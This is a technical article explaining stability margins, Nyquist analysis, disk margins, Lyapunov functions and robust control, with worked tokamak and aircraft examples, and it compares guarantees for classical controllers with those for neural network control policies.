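# Stability margins and robustness guarantees in classical control and in neural network policies

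## Feedback loops, learned policies and what a stability guarantee says

Control engineers make a machine hold a speed, position or temperature by continuously measuring and correcting it. A control loop can fail even when every component works, because a correction that arrives too late or too strongly can make the error grow with each pass around the loop. Engineers therefore want to know in advance how far the real machine can differ from their model before the loop becomes unstable. This allowance is called the stability margin, and engineers can compute it for linear controllers. Researchers now also train neural networks as controllers, and such networks have run on fusion experiments and on the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory. The evidence for them comes mostly from simulations and trial runs, which support a different kind of conclusion from a computed margin or a proof.

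### The loop and its parts

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes control as a cycle of sensing, computation and actuation. The plant is the physical system under control, including the actuators that act on it and the sensors that measure it. The controller is the rule, usually software, that turns measurements into actuator commands. Feedback means that each command depends on measurements that earlier commands have influenced.

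In a car with cruise control, the car is the plant, the speedometer is the sensor and the throttle is the actuator. The controller compares the measured speed with the set speed and adjusts the fuel. Caltech's *Cruise control*, a companion page to the textbook, simulates a jump in the set speed for cars whose masses vary by a factor of three. Every car reaches the new speed in about five seconds, although the controller isn't given the mass. If a heavy car lags, the speed error persists, so the controller keeps adding fuel.

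A plant, the system being controlled, is open-loop unstable if it runs away from its operating point when no controller acts. This is often true of the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device that confines hot ionised gas with magnetic coils. Coils above and below the plasma pull on it to stretch it vertically. If the plasma shifts upward a little, the upper coil pulls harder and the lower coil pulls less, so the shift grows. The Wright brothers' Flyer was also open-loop unstable, and its pilot had to keep correcting the rudder to stay in the air. A car with a fixed throttle, by contrast, settles at some speed by itself.

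The growth rate $\gamma$ measures how fast the plant moves away from equilibrium. A small displacement $z_0$ grows to $z_0 e^{\gamma t}$ after a time $t$. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) gives sample values of 5 to 20 per second for ITER, the large international tokamak, 30 to 120 for NSTX-U at Princeton and 100 to 400 for DIII-D in San Diego. A displacement doubles in about 140 milliseconds at 5 per second and in less than 2 milliseconds at 400 per second.

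Feedback can stabilize such a plant, but it can also destabilize one that was stable without it. For example, a sound system can howl when its microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker.

### Linear models, delay and saturation

To predict what a loop will do, engineers write down a model. The state $x$ is the list of numbers that suffices to predict the future motion, such as positions and velocities, or the currents in a tokamak's coils and walls. With input $u$ and measurement $y$, the model takes the form

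$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,u), \qquad y = h(x,u).$$

An operating point is a state and input at which $f$ is zero, so that nothing changes. Linearization replaces the curved functions $f$ and $h$ by their slopes at that point. If $x$, $u$ and $y$ now stand for deviations from the operating point, the result is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx + Du.$$

For a car in fourth gear at 25 metres per second on a level road, Åström and Murray obtain $dx/dt = -0.0101\,x + 1.32\,u$, where $x$ is the speed error and $u$ the change in throttle. The negative coefficient of $x$ means that a speed error dies out even under a fixed throttle, with a time constant of about 100 seconds. In a model with several states, the eigenvalues of $A$ play the same role. Each eigenvalue gives the exponential rate of one natural motion of the plant, and a positive real part means that the motion grows. In a linearized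 tokamak model, the vertical instability appears as an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

The linear approximation can be good. When Åström and Murray simulated a car climbing a four-degree hill under cruise control, the linear and nonlinear models gave nearly the same speed. The theorem that justifies linearization gives a weaker guarantee than this result may suggest. If the linearized loop is stable, the nonlinear loop returns to its operating point after any sufficiently small deviation, but the theorem doesn't specify how small the deviation must be.

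A linear model can also be described by its frequency response. If the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output settles to a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled by a gain and shifted by a phase. The gain and phase at every frequency make up the frequency response. Setting $s = i\omega$ in the transfer function $G(s) = C(sI-A)^{-1}B + D$ gives the response at frequency $\omega$. The poles of $G$ are the values of $s$ at which it becomes infinite. Each pole $p$ corresponds to a motion $e^{pt}$, so the plant is unstable if any pole has a positive real part.

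Transfer functions make feedback a matter of algebra. For a plant $P$ and a controller $C(s)$ in the usual loop, the path from set point to output has the transfer function

$$\frac{PC}{1+PC}.$$

If $PC = -1$ at some frequency, the denominator is zero and the loop can sustain an oscillation at that frequency with no input. Gain, phase, delay and disk margins all measure how far a stable loop is from that condition.

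Delay pushes a feedback loop towards instability. A pure delay of $\tau$ seconds has the transfer function $e^{-s\tau}$, which leaves the size of a signal unchanged but adds a phase lag of $\omega\tau$ radians. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds adds about 6 degrees of lag at 1,000 radians per second and 57 degrees at 10,000. This has little effect on a slow loop, but an unstable plant needs a fast controller. Wai and colleagues report that a delay of 0.1 milliseconds is enough to perceptibly affect vertical stabilization on NSTX-U. As a rule of thumb, they recommend keeping hardware and software delays 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude shorter than the growth time $1/\gamma$. They also warn that simulations without any delay often lead to unphysical conclusions about stability.

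The linear model also leaves out actuator saturation. A throttle cannot open beyond fully open, and a power supply has a maximum voltage $V_{max}$. In a coil of inductance $L$, changing the current by $\Delta I$ therefore takes at least roughly $L\,\Delta I/V_{max}$. While an actuator is at its limit, a larger error produces no larger correction, so the loop is effectively open. In a car this causes a delay of a few seconds, but an unstable plant may meanwhile move so far that the actuator's full force can no longer bring it back.

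### PID, LQR and neural policies

The commonest controller is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID. With $e$ for the difference between the desired and the measured value, it computes

$$u = k_p e + k_i \int e\,dt + k_d \frac{de}{dt}.$$

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term accumulates past error, which is why a car on a long hill returns to its set speed instead of settling slightly below it. The derivative term anticipates future error from the current trend. According to Åström and Murray, PID control solves more than 95 per cent of industrial control problems, often without the derivative term. Wai and colleagues describe proportional-derivative control as the most widely used and successful technique for controlling the vertical position of a plasma.

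A linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, obtains its gains from an optimization. The controller is $u = -Kx$, and the designer chooses weights $Q_x$ and $Q_u$ and computes the matrix $K$ that minimizes

$$\int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q_x x + u^\top Q_u u\right) dt$$

on the linear model. The weights set the price of error against the price of effort. In a textbook example with a vectored-thrust aircraft, a heavier weight on the input makes the response more sluggish. LQR needs the whole state, so where the sensors supply only part of it, a second algorithm called an observer estimates the rest from the model and the measurements.

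A neural policy replaces the controller's formula with a neural network. "Policy" is the machine learning term for a controller, and the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) uses "feedback controller (or policy)" for a single object. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) write out the simplest case in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*. The measurement $y$ enters as $w_0$, each layer computes $w_{l+1} = \phi(W_l w_l + b_l)$, and the last layer gives the command $u = W_L w_L + b_L$. The matrices $W_l$ and vectors $b_l$ are learned in training, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent. Without $\phi$, the policy would be a linear gain plus a constant. With $\phi$, its effective gain changes with the state, so the transfer function of its linearization describes it only near one operating point. Some networks also store information over time, which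 helps when the sensors do not measure the whole state.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a policy. The designer writes a reward $r$, for instance a high score for small errors and gentle commands, and an algorithm adjusts the network to maximize the average total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T r(x(t),u(t))\,dt\right]$$

over many runs with random starting states and disturbances. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, point out that most such algorithms explore all possible actions on the way, which may harm a real machine. The runs therefore usually take place in a simulator.

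This objective is an average that stops at time $T$, whereas stability concerns every starting state in question and has no end time. A policy that loses the plasma once in a thousand runs can score almost as well as one that never does, unless the designer makes the penalty for a loss very large. Junnarkar and colleagues observe that networks trained by standard methods have no guarantee on closed-loop behaviour. They see this as a barrier in aerospace, where regulators commonly state robustness requirements as stability margins.

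### Four claims about stability

"The controller is stable" can mean at least four things, and a toy plasma with a single state is enough to tell them apart. Let $z$ be the vertical displacement in centimetres and let the coils impose a corrective velocity $v$, so that $dz/dt = \gamma z + v$. Choose the controller $v = -kz$. The loop then obeys

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (\gamma - k)\,z,$$

and it settles exactly when the gain $k$ exceeds the growth rate $\gamma$.

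Suppose the designer's model has $\gamma = 100$ per second and the designer picks $k = 120$. The loop is stable on the nominal model, as the line above proves. But the 100 comes from a model, and Wai and colleagues caution that models that treat the plasma as a rigid body tend to underpredict the vertical growth rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2. If the true growth rate is 150, the same controller fails to stabilize the plasma, even though the proof is correct for the nominal model.

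A more careful designer asks for stability for every plant in an uncertainty set, here all growth rates from 100 to 200, and picks $k = 250$. Junnarkar and colleagues set up neural training the same way, maximizing the reward subject to the condition that the controller stabilizes every plant in a stated set. The guarantee covers only plants in the set. The designer's set includes no plants with delay, and the higher gain reduces the delay the loop can tolerate. At $\gamma = 100$, the loop tolerates an extra delay of about 8.8 milliseconds with gain 120, but only about 5.1 milliseconds with gain 250.

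Both arguments assumed unlimited actuators. If the coils can impose at most 200 centimetres per second, no controller, linear or neural, can recover the plasma from a displacement beyond $200/\gamma$, because the plasma then runs away faster than full power can push it back. The stable loops above bring the plasma back from any smaller displacement, so their region of attraction is the interval from $-200/\gamma$ to $200/\gamma$. Stability from every state in a region is a third claim. Tokamak engineers use simulation to compute a similar quantity, the largest sudden vertical shift from which the controller can still recover the plasma.

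| True growth rate (1/s) | Gain 120 | Gain 250 | Largest recoverable displacement with gain 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | settles at 20/s | settles at 150/s | 2 cm |
| 150 | runs away at 30/s | settles at 100/s | 1.3 cm |
| 200 | runs away at 80/s | settles at 50/s | 1 cm |

The fourth claim is that the loop was stable in the runs tried. Suppose engineers make 100 runs, each starting within half a centimetre of the centre, and the plasma returns every time. These runs don't show what happens from a start at 1.5 centimetres, where the plasma would not return if the growth rate is 200. Even for starts like those tried, 100 successes in independent random runs are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Short runs can also miss a slow instability, because a deviation that grows at 0.01 per second increases by only about a tenth in ten seconds.

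The claims can be combined, for example into stability from every state in a region for every plant in a set. Successful runs do not imply any of the other three claims, but runs on hardware do test the real machine, whereas a proof always concerns a model. This is true even if the model is enlarged into an uncertainty set or learned from data. The stability certificates of Berkenkamp and colleagues, for example, depend on a statistical model of the plant and on assumptions about how regular its dynamics are. Åström and Murray note that engineers can often design feedback from comparatively simple models, because feedback itself corrects for much of what the model leaves out, as the cruise control did with the car's mass. Someone still has to show by measurement that the real plant lies inside the uncertainty set.

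The evidence that engineers and researchers offer for a controller, classical or learned, falls into six kinds:

- Proofs from a model, often by way of a Lyapunov function, a positive quantity that decreases along every trajectory.
- Computer-checked proofs, in which a program verifies a condition on a trained network over a whole region of states.
- Counterexamples and failures, where a loop with a guarantee or a good record goes unstable and exposes the assumption that broke.
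- Simulation under perturbation, with masses, delays, growth rates or disturbances varied on purpose.
- Measured margins, which engineers find by adding gain or delay to a working loop until it fails, or by recording its frequency response.
- Trials on hardware, where the plant is real but the runs are few and their conditions limited.

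## Gain, phase, delay and disk margins

Engineers can calculate a stability margin from a linear model or measure it on a working loop, so margins appear in both proofs and tests. If the loop transfer function is $L = PC$, the condition for a self-sustaining oscillation is $L = -1$.

### The Nyquist criterion

Suppose an engineer cuts the loop at one point and sends in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. The wave passes through the plant and the controller and comes back multiplied by $-L(i\omega)$, where the minus sign appears because the controller subtracts the measurement from the set point. If $L(i\omega) = -1$, the wave returns unchanged, and it would continue by itself if the engineer reconnected the loop.

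Many loops, including the one worked out below, are stable even when the wave comes back in step and larger than before. Harry Nyquist of Bell Laboratories published the correct test for stability in 1932, and Felix Strecker had found it independently at Siemens in 1930. As $\omega$ runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, $L(i\omega)$ traces a closed curve in the complex plane. The loop is stable exactly when this curve winds anticlockwise around the point $-1$ once for every unstable pole of $L$. If plant and controller are both stable, the curve must not wind around $-1$ at all.

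The test works because the poles of the closed loop are the zeros of $1+L$. The argument principle relates the winding of $1+L$ around zero to the number of its zeros minus the number of its poles in the unstable half of the plane. An engineer who knows how many unstable poles $L$ has can therefore use the curve to find how many the closed loop has. Apart from that number, the test needs only a frequency response, and it handles pure delays exactly. As gain or phase changes gradually, a stable loop becomes unstable only when its curve reaches $-1$, so a margin has to measure how much change the loop can tolerate before that happens.

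### Margins of a simple unstable loop

The toy plasma from before, with $dz/dt = \gamma z + v$ and $v = -Kz$, is enough to calculate every margin by hand. Measuring the controller gain in units of the growth rate, $k = K/\gamma$, gives

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{s/\gamma - 1}, \qquad L(s) = \frac{k}{s/\gamma - 1}.$$

The gains of 120 and 250 at a growth rate of 100 correspond to $k = 1.2$ and $k = 2.5$. The plant has one unstable pole, at $s = \gamma$. Its Nyquist curve goes once anticlockwise around a circle whose diameter runs from $-k$ to 0. The circle encloses $-1$ exactly when $k > 1$, which matches the earlier condition $K > \gamma$.

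*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines the margins by how far a factor $f$ multiplying $L$ can move from 1 before the loop becomes unstable. For the gain margin, $f$ is a positive real number, and the margin consists of a lower and an upper limit on $f$. With $k = 2$, the lower limit is 0.5 and there is no upper limit. Every open-loop unstable plant has a lower limit above zero, because with too little gain the controller cannot stabilize it. Engineers often state these factors in decibels, as $20\log_{10} f$, so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB.

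With $K$ fixed, doubling the true growth rate halves $k$, so the lower limit of 0.5 also means that the loop tolerates growth rates below twice the model's value. The error that Wai and colleagues report for rigid plasma models could use up the whole margin by itself.

For the phase margin, $f = e^{-i\phi}$ adds a lag of $\phi$ without changing the gain. The critical frequency is the crossover frequency $\omega_c$, where $|L| = 1$. In the example,

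$$\omega_c = \gamma\sqrt{k^2-1},$$

which is $1.73\gamma$ for $k = 2$. The phase of $L$ there is $-120$ degrees, 60 degrees short of $-180$, so the phase margin is 60 degrees.

A delay $\tau$ destabilizes the loop when its lag at crossover, $\omega_c\tau$, reaches the phase margin. The delay margin is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency, or the smallest such ratio if $|L|$ equals 1 at several frequencies. For the example,

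$$\tau_{max} = \frac{\arctan\sqrt{k^2-1}}{\gamma\sqrt{k^2-1}}.$$

With $k = 2$ the delay margin is about $0.60/\gamma$, or 1.2 milliseconds at a growth rate of 500 per second. Because $\arctan x$ is smaller than $x$ for every positive $x$, the delay margin is below $1/\gamma$ for every stabilizing proportional gain. A designer can approach that limit only by lowering $k$ towards 1, where the gain margin vanishes.

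| $k$ | Lower gain limit | Phase margin | Delay margin at $\gamma = 500$/s | Symmetric disk margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 34° | 1.8 ms | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60° | 1.2 ms | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 78° | 0.56 ms | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 84° | 0.30 ms | 1.64 |

Raising the gain improves every entry except the delay margin. At $k = 10$ the phase margin is 84 degrees, but the crossover frequency is so high that a delay of 0.3 milliseconds eliminates it. An engineer who quotes a phase margin for a fast unstable plant should also quote the crossover frequency.

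### Sensitivity functions and the disk margin

Two transfer functions describe how close the whole Nyquist curve comes to $-1$:

$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}, \qquad T = \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad S + T = 1.$$

The sensitivity $S$ is the factor by which feedback changes a disturbance at the plant's output. The complementary sensitivity $T$ is the transfer function from set point to output, and $-T$ is the transfer function from sensor noise to output. Because $|S| = 1/|1+L|$ and $|1+L|$ is the distance from the curve to $-1$, the peak of $|S|$ is the reciprocal of the shortest distance. A peak of 4 means the curve comes within 0.25 of $-1$.

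At $k = 2$ the Nyquist circle is centred at $-1$ with radius 1, so $|S| = 1$ at every frequency. This controller stabilizes the plant but doesn't reduce disturbances at any frequency. An LQR that measures the full state guarantees that the Nyquist curve stays at least 1 away from $-1$ on any plant, but adding an observer removes the guarantee.

The disk margin allows gain and phase to change together, by letting $f$ be complex. Seiler and colleagues use the family

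$$f = \frac{1 + \frac{1-\sigma}{2}\,\delta}{1 - \frac{1+\sigma}{2}\,\delta}, \qquad |\delta| < \alpha,$$

where $\delta$ is any complex number smaller than $\alpha$. As long as $\alpha$ is not too large, these factors fill a disk around $f = 1$. The skew $\sigma$ sets whether the disk allows more increase or more decrease of gain, and at $\sigma = 0$ the two are equal as factors. For a chosen skew, the disk margin $\alpha_{max}$ is the largest $\alpha$ for which every $f$ in the family leaves the loop stable.

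Its formula follows in one step. Putting this $f$ into $1 + fL = 0$ and rearranging gives $\left(S + \frac{\sigma-1}{2}\right)\delta = 1$, which has no solution while $\delta$ is small enough. Hence

$$\alpha_{max} = \frac{1}{\max_\omega \left|S(i\omega) + \frac{\sigma-1}{2}\right|}.$$

The peak frequency also gives a specific $f$ that destabilizes the loop, and engineers can insert this $f$ into a detailed nonlinear simulation as a worst case. For the symmetric disk, $\sigma = 0$ and the expression inside the bars is $(S-T)/2$. A symmetric margin $\alpha_{max}$ below 2 guarantees that the loop stays stable under a gain factor between $(2-\alpha_{max})/(2+\alpha_{max})$ and its reciprocal, or under a phase change up to $2\arctan(\alpha_{max}/2)$.

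In the example with $k = 2$, $|S-T|/2$ peaks at 1.5 at zero frequency. The symmetric disk margin is therefore 2/3, which guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.5 to 2 or phase shifts of up to 37 degrees. These ranges are narrower than the separate gain and phase margins because the disk also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. At a gain factor of 0.6, for instance, the disk guarantees stability for phase shifts of up to 25 degrees, while the loop tolerates up to 34.

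The disk margin depends considerably on the choice of skew. With $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes the reciprocal of the peak of $|S|$, and the same loop has a disk margin of 1, which guarantees stability for all gains above 0.5 and a phase margin of 60 degrees. With $\sigma = -1$ it becomes the reciprocal of the peak of $|T|$, and the disk margin is 0.5, which guarantees stability for gains from 0.5 to 1.5 and a phase margin of 29 degrees. All of these margins are correct, but a disk margin is hard to interpret if its skew isn't given.

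### Why separate gain and phase margins can mislead

The gain and phase margins depend on the Nyquist curve only where it crosses the negative real axis and where $|L| = 1$. Between those points the curve can pass close to $-1$ without affecting either margin. This happens to some extent even in an ordinary loop. For $L = 25/(s^3+10s^2+10s+10)$, Seiler and colleagues calculate an upper gain limit of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29 degrees. From the disk margin of 0.46, they construct a perturbation that destabilizes the loop with a 23 per cent gain increase and 23 degrees of lag. The lag is close to the phase margin, but the gain increase is far smaller than the gain limit alone would allow.

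Seiler and colleagues also give a seventh-order loop that tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1 and has a phase margin of 45 degrees, but whose Nyquist curve passes within about 0.12 of $-1$. Evaluating its transfer function near 2.35 radians per second shows that 10 per cent more gain combined with 5 degrees more phase lag would bring the loop to the edge of instability. They cite Zhou, Doyle and Glover's textbook *Robust and Optimal Control* (1996) for a way to construct such loops. Junnarkar and colleagues note that in some systems with large classical margins, an arbitrarily small combination of gain and phase changes can cause instability.

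An optimizer working over a rich class of controllers can improve both the gain and phase margins while moving the Nyquist curve closer to $-1$. Engineers who shaped simple controllers by hand rarely met this problem, because those controllers had too few adjustable parameters to produce it. Neural networks are a very rich class of controllers, which is a good reason to prefer disk margins when judging them.

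Real hardware changes in gain and phase at once. Seiler and colleagues compare a simple design model with measured frequency responses of many Seagate hard disk drives. The model fits up to 2 to 3 radians per second on a normalized frequency scale, and above that the drives differ from it in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45 degrees might be enough if crossover stays below that range, but not if the designer pushes it higher. Plotting the disk margin, $|S(i\omega) + (\sigma-1)/2|^{-1}$, against frequency lets an engineer compare the allowed variation with the model error at each frequency. The plot can also reveal a small margin away from crossover, such as one caused by a poorly damped vibration.

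### What aerospace standards require

The 1975 US military specification MIL-F-9490D set margins for the flight control systems of piloted aircraft. The required margins depend on the aircraft's speed and the frequency of its mode of motion. The limit airspeed in the table is a structural design limit above the normal operating range.

| Mode frequency | Operating speeds | Limit airspeed |
|---|---|---|
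| Below 0.06 Hz | 4.5 dB, 30° | 3 dB, 20° |
| 0.06 Hz to the first aeroelastic mode | 6 dB, 45° | 4.5 dB, 30° |
| Above the first aeroelastic mode | 8 dB, 60° | 6 dB, 45° |

The gain requirement applied to both increases and decreases in gain. At 15 per cent above the limit airspeed, the aircraft only had to be stable at its nominal gain and phase. The margins had to hold for the least favourable centre of gravity, mass distribution and external stores. They were based on earlier successful aircraft rather than on a calculation of model error. A contractor could also derive its own margins from expected manufacturing tolerances, wear and modelling error, provided they were approved and were at least half the tabulated values.

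The revised edition, the Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), is inactive for new designs, which use the industry standard SAE AS94900 instead. That standard still requires a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The worked example meets this requirement with $k = 2$, but with $k = 1.2$ its margins are only 1.6 dB and 34 degrees.

For launch vehicles, a NASA bulletin (2022) gives a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 30 degrees as best practice for rigid-body motion, before engineers vary the model's parameters. Engineers calculate the margins on a series of linear models along the ascent and also run nonlinear simulations. The values are not binding, because NASA has no standard for launch vehicle flight control requirements, but crewed launch vehicles have kept at least 30 degrees. The European space standard ECSS (2008) explicitly connects margins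 to uncertainty, with clauses on defining uncertainty domains, choosing the points in the loop to check, justifying the margin indicators and verifying the margins over those domains.

### Measuring margins on a running loop

The most direct way to measure a gain margin is to raise the gain until the loop begins to oscillate. For an unstable plant, engineers also lower the gain until control starts to fail. They can measure the delay margin similarly, by adding delay in the control software until the loop begins to oscillate. These tests take the plant to the edge of instability, so engineers often perform them in simulation. For NASA's Space Launch System rocket, they raised the loop gain in simulation to the point of neutral stability at every second of the ascent.

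A gentler method adds a small test signal $d$ to the controller's command $c$, so that the plant receives $u = c + d$. With the set point constant, $c = -Lu$. At each frequency the engineer can therefore obtain

$$L = -\frac{c}{u}, \qquad S = \frac{u}{d}$$

from recorded signals, and then read off every margin. The loop stays closed throughout, which makes the method usable on unstable plants.

The test signal has to be strong enough to stand out from noise and disturbances. A second NASA bulletin (2022) says that identifying gain and phase margins for propellant slosh in rocket tanks may take long dwell times. A slosh instability can grow so slowly, and the flight can excite it so little, that it does not appear in the data. The bulletin therefore warns that an ascent without visible slosh does not demonstrate robust stability. When testers raise the gain on an aircraft, a low-frequency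 mode usually becomes unstable first and prevents them from measuring the gain margins at higher frequencies, so manufacturers demonstrate most of those by analysis.

### What margins leave out

All these margins describe a linearized loop, so they apply to small signals. Saturation acts like a loss of gain that grows with the error. In the example with $k = 2$ and a maximum corrective velocity $v_{max}$, the effective gain falls to the lower gain limit at the largest recoverable displacement, $v_{max}/\gamma$. Raising $k$ to 10 improves the gain, phase and disk margins but does not change this displacement. For a neural policy, a margin measured at one operating point may not hold at another even without saturation.

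The classical margins also assume that the perturbation stays constant. A gain that varies quickly can destabilize a loop that is stable at every fixed value in the range, just as a child can make a swing go higher by changing posture in rhythm, although the swing would come to rest with the child in any fixed posture. The disk margin can cover varying gains. Junnarkar and colleagues let $\delta$ be nonlinear or time-varying, as long as it never amplifies the energy of a signal by more than the corresponding bound. A symmetric disk margin of 2/3 then covers gain factors that move between 0.5 and 2 at any speed. This guarantee applies at the point where $f$ enters the loop, and rapid changes elsewhere in the plant need a separate analysis.

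Single-loop margins also miss coupling between loops. When a plant has several actuators and sensors, engineers usually check one loop at a time while keeping the others at their nominal values, as MIL-F-9490D prescribed. Seiler and colleagues use a simplified spinning satellite with two control inputs to show how this procedure can fail. Each loop alone tolerates any positive gain factor and 90 degrees of phase, but gain factors of 0.9 on one input and 1.1 on the other together make the satellite unstable.

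The reason is visible in the closed-loop equation. With gain factors $f_1$ and $f_2$, the poles are the roots of

$$s^2 + (f_1+f_2)\,s + f_1 f_2 + 100\,(1-f_1)(1-f_2) = 0.$$

If either factor equals 1, the last term disappears and the loop is stable for every positive value of the other. With factors of 0.9 and 1.1, the last term is $-1$, the constant part of the equation falls to $-0.01$, and one root becomes positive.

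A multi-loop disk margin lets each channel have its own $f$. For the satellite, this margin is about 0.1, which guarantees stability only for gain factors between 0.905 and 1.105 when both inputs vary. Adding independent changes at the two outputs roughly halves the allowed variation. Simultaneous perturbations reduce the margin less in an aircraft pitch controller that Seiler and colleagues analyse. Its guaranteed gain range is 0.44 to 2.26 with a perturbation at the plant input alone, and 0.65 to 1.54 when the aerodynamic force and moment also vary independently. Multi-loop margins are computed with the structured singular value, which measures the smallest set of simultaneous perturbations that destabilizes a loop. Its exact value is hard to compute, but efficient algorithms give upper and lower bounds.

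## Lyapunov functions and robust-control certificates

Lyapunov functions give information about how far from its operating point a plant can start and still return, which gain and phase margins do not. They apply to nonlinear loops, including loops that contain a neural network. Robust control deals with a different weakness of stability proofs, the mismatch between the model and the plant. Both methods produce a certificate, a mathematical object such as a function or a solved matrix inequality that proves a stability claim about a stated model.

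### Lyapunov conditions and the region of attraction

Let $dx/dt = f(x)$ describe the closed loop, with the operating point at $x = 0$. A Lyapunov function $V$ satisfies $V(0) = 0$ and, for every other state,

$$V(x) > 0, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) < 0.$$

The Lyapunov function $V$ resembles stored energy that decreases until the system comes to rest. An engineer can check the stability conditions on $V$ from the dynamics $f$ alone, without solving the equations of motion. If $dV/dt$ is sometimes zero away from the operating point, the conditions prove only that the state stays near that point.

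Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, illustrates the difference with a pendulum that has friction. Its mechanical energy is the obvious candidate for $V$. But friction removes no energy at the instants when the pendulum reverses direction, so energy proves only that the pendulum stays near the bottom. A modified function that includes a product of angle and velocity decreases strictly and proves that the pendulum comes to rest. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the failure of one candidate doesn't show that a loop is unstable.

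For a linear loop $dx/dt = Ax$, engineers can restrict the search to $V = x^\top P x$ with a positive definite matrix $P$. The Lyapunov condition then becomes the linear matrix inequality $A^\top P + PA < 0$, which has a solution exactly when the loop is stable. No comparable general method exists for nonlinear loops, so a designer must guess or search for $V$. The search can still be worthwhile because a designer often needs only a controller that is guaranteed to do the task, not the optimal one (Tedrake, 2024, *Underactuated Robotics*).

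The Lyapunov conditions need to hold only in a region around the operating point. Suppose a sublevel set, the set of states with $V(x) \le c$, is bounded and $dV/dt < 0$ throughout it except at the operating point. A trajectory that starts inside cannot leave, because $V$ would have to rise above $c$. It therefore converges to the operating point, so the sublevel set lies within the region of attraction.

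The full region where $dV/dt < 0$ may not be safe, because a trajectory can cross its boundary while $V$ is still falling and then diverge. Engineers therefore look for the largest sublevel set of $V$ that fits inside this region. With a quadratic $V$, these sets are ellipsoids. The true region of attraction usually has another shape, so the certified region is often much smaller than the true one.

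### A neural controller with one unit

The toy plasma is simple enough to find the region exactly. Let $y$ be the displacement, and measure the command $u$ by the displacement it can just hold in balance. The plant is then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \gamma\,(y + u),$$

with the same transfer function $P(s) = 1/(s/\gamma - 1)$ as before. The smallest neural controller has one hyperbolic-tangent unit:

$$u = -U\tanh\!\left(\frac{ky}{U}\right).$$

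Near $y = 0$ it acts like the linear controller $u = -ky$, and its output never exceeds $U$. With $V = y^2$,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2\gamma y\left(y - U\tanh\frac{ky}{U}\right),$$

which is negative as long as $|y| < U\tanh(k|y|/U)$. Solving for the point of equality gives the certified region.

| $k$ | Lower gain limit | Certified region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | $\lvert y\rvert < 0.958\,U$ |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | $\lvert y\rvert < 0.859\,U$ |
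| 1.1 | 0.91 | $\lvert y\rvert < 0.503\,U$ |

The certificate isn't conservative because this plant has only one state, and the plasma runs away if it starts anywhere beyond the certified limit. A linear controller with its output clipped at $U$ would recover every displacement below $U$, but the tanh unit approaches full output only gradually, so it recovers a smaller range.

Suppose the controller has $k = 2$ and a faulty sensor reports only 55 per cent of the displacement. The effective $k$ falls to 1.1, which is within the gain margin, so the loop remains stable, but the safe region shrinks by almost half. If the power supply instead delivers only 55 per cent of the commanded output, both the effective $k$ and the maximum output fall, and the region shrinks to $0.277\,U$. The linearized loop is identical in both cases, so any margin calculated from it is the same for both faults.

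An error in the growth rate has a similar effect. If the true rate is 1.5 times the model's value, the region for $k = 2$ shrinks from $0.958\,U$ to $0.517\,U$. The region vanishes if the true rate is twice the model's value.

### The small-gain theorem and multiplicative uncertainty

In robust control, a single proof must cover every plant in an uncertainty set. Many of these proofs use the small-gain theorem, which applies to two stable blocks connected in a feedback loop. A block's gain is the largest factor by which it can multiply a signal's size, measured as the square root of the signal's energy. For a stable linear block, the gain is the peak magnitude of its frequency response. If the product of the two gains is below 1, every signal shrinks as it travels around the loop, so the loop is stable.

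The small-gain theorem doesn't depend on phase, so it also covers nonlinear and time-varying blocks. It is of little use when applied directly to the plant and controller, because it requires stable blocks and a loop gain below 1, while the plant may be unstable and effective feedback usually needs a loop gain above 1. Engineers instead apply it to the feedback loop between the model error and the nominal closed-loop system.

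Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, develop this idea for multiplicative uncertainty. The set contains all plants

$$\tilde P = (1 + W\Delta)\,P,$$

where $P$ is the nominal model and $\Delta$ is any stable transfer function whose magnitude stays below 1. The weight $W$ is fixed, and $|W(i\omega)|$ states the largest relative model error at each frequency. A controller that stabilizes $P$ also stabilizes the whole set exactly when

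$$|W(i\omega)\,T(i\omega)| < 1 \quad\text{at every frequency,}$$

where $T$ is the complementary sensitivity.

The proof uses the Nyquist criterion and the identity

$$1 + (1 + W\Delta)L = (1+L)(1 + W\Delta T).$$

If $|WT| < 1$ at every frequency, the last factor stays within a disk around 1 that excludes zero. It therefore cannot wind around zero, so the perturbed curve winds around $-1$ the same number of times as the nominal one. If $|WT|$ reaches 1 at some frequency, Doyle and colleagues show that an allowed $\Delta$ can make the factor zero there.

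For the toy plasma with $k = 2$, $T = 2/(s/\gamma + 1)$, which peaks at 2 at zero frequency. The low-frequency model error must therefore stay under 50 per cent. This limit rises to 71 per cent at $\omega = \gamma$ and to 100 per cent at crossover. With $k = 1.2$, the low-frequency limit is only 17 per cent.

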